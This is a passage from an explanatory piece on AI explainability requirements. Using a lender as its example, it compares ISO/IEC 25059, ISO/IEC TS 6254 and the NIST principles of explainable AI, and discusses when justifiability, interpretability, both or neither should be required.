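Technical standards provide terms for such requirements but leave most of the thresholds to the organization. According to Habibullah, ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality model for AI systems, specifies eight high-level qualities, including maintainability. Its 2023 edition doesn't list justifiability or interpretability as a separate quality. The nearest entry is transparency, which concerns whether stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system. A lender could meet that requirement by documenting a model well, even if nobody can interpret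 the model.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is about explainability and interpretability. It describes what different groups may want from an explanation and which methods suit those aims at each stage of a system's life. The lender can use it to fill in the audience and evidence rows of its table. Because it only gives guidance on choosing methods, the lender still has to decide how well a method must perform. A contract that cites an ISO standard should give the edition, because ISO revises its standards.

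The American standards agency NIST published four principles of explainable AI in 2021:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

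NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A lender could satisfy the first three principles by telling an applicant clearly and truthfully that it refused her loan because of her postcode, even if the refusal was indefensible. The principles also don't require anyone to be able to read everything the model has learned. They are closest to a requirement for faithful explanations plus a reliability condition. A lender that adopted them would still need its own requirements for justifiability and interpretability.

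### When to demand each

Whether a system should meet one requirement, both or neither depends on how much harm a wrong output could do, whether people can check it, and who needs an answer. A program that sorts the lender's incoming letters by department needs neither. If it sends a letter to the wrong desk, someone there will notice and forward it, so the lender only needs to know how often this happens.

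Justifiability alone is enough when people can check the reasons without knowing how the software reached the output. For example, a lender might use a language model to answer an officer's questions about an applicant's file. Nobody can read the whole network, but the lender can require the model to cite a page for each claim and then test whether officers catch false claims. The same applies to the payslip reader.

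A model that analysts use only to study past loans needs to be interpretable but not justifiable. The analysts need to be able to read the model to learn from it, but it makes no decisions that the lender would have to justify to an applicant. If the lender later turns one of the analysts' findings into a lending rule, it will have to justify the refusals that result.

A lender should require both justifiability and interpretability from a system that refuses loans. A refusal can do serious harm, and nobody can find out whether the refused applicant would have repaid. The applicant needs reasons she can dispute, and an auditor needs to be able to find a postcode penalty that those reasons omit. Because the lender's data are in tables, an interpretable model will probably be almost as accurate as an opaque one.

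The hardest cases are those where mistakes could do serious harm, people can't easily check the outputs, and nobody can interpret the model. Suppose the lender wants a language model to judge whether an applicant's letter gives a convincing excuse for a missed payment. Good test results would help, but they would depend on someone's opinion of which excuses are convincing. Until the lender has a better test, it should use the model only to find the relevant passages, and have an officer read the letter and make the decision.
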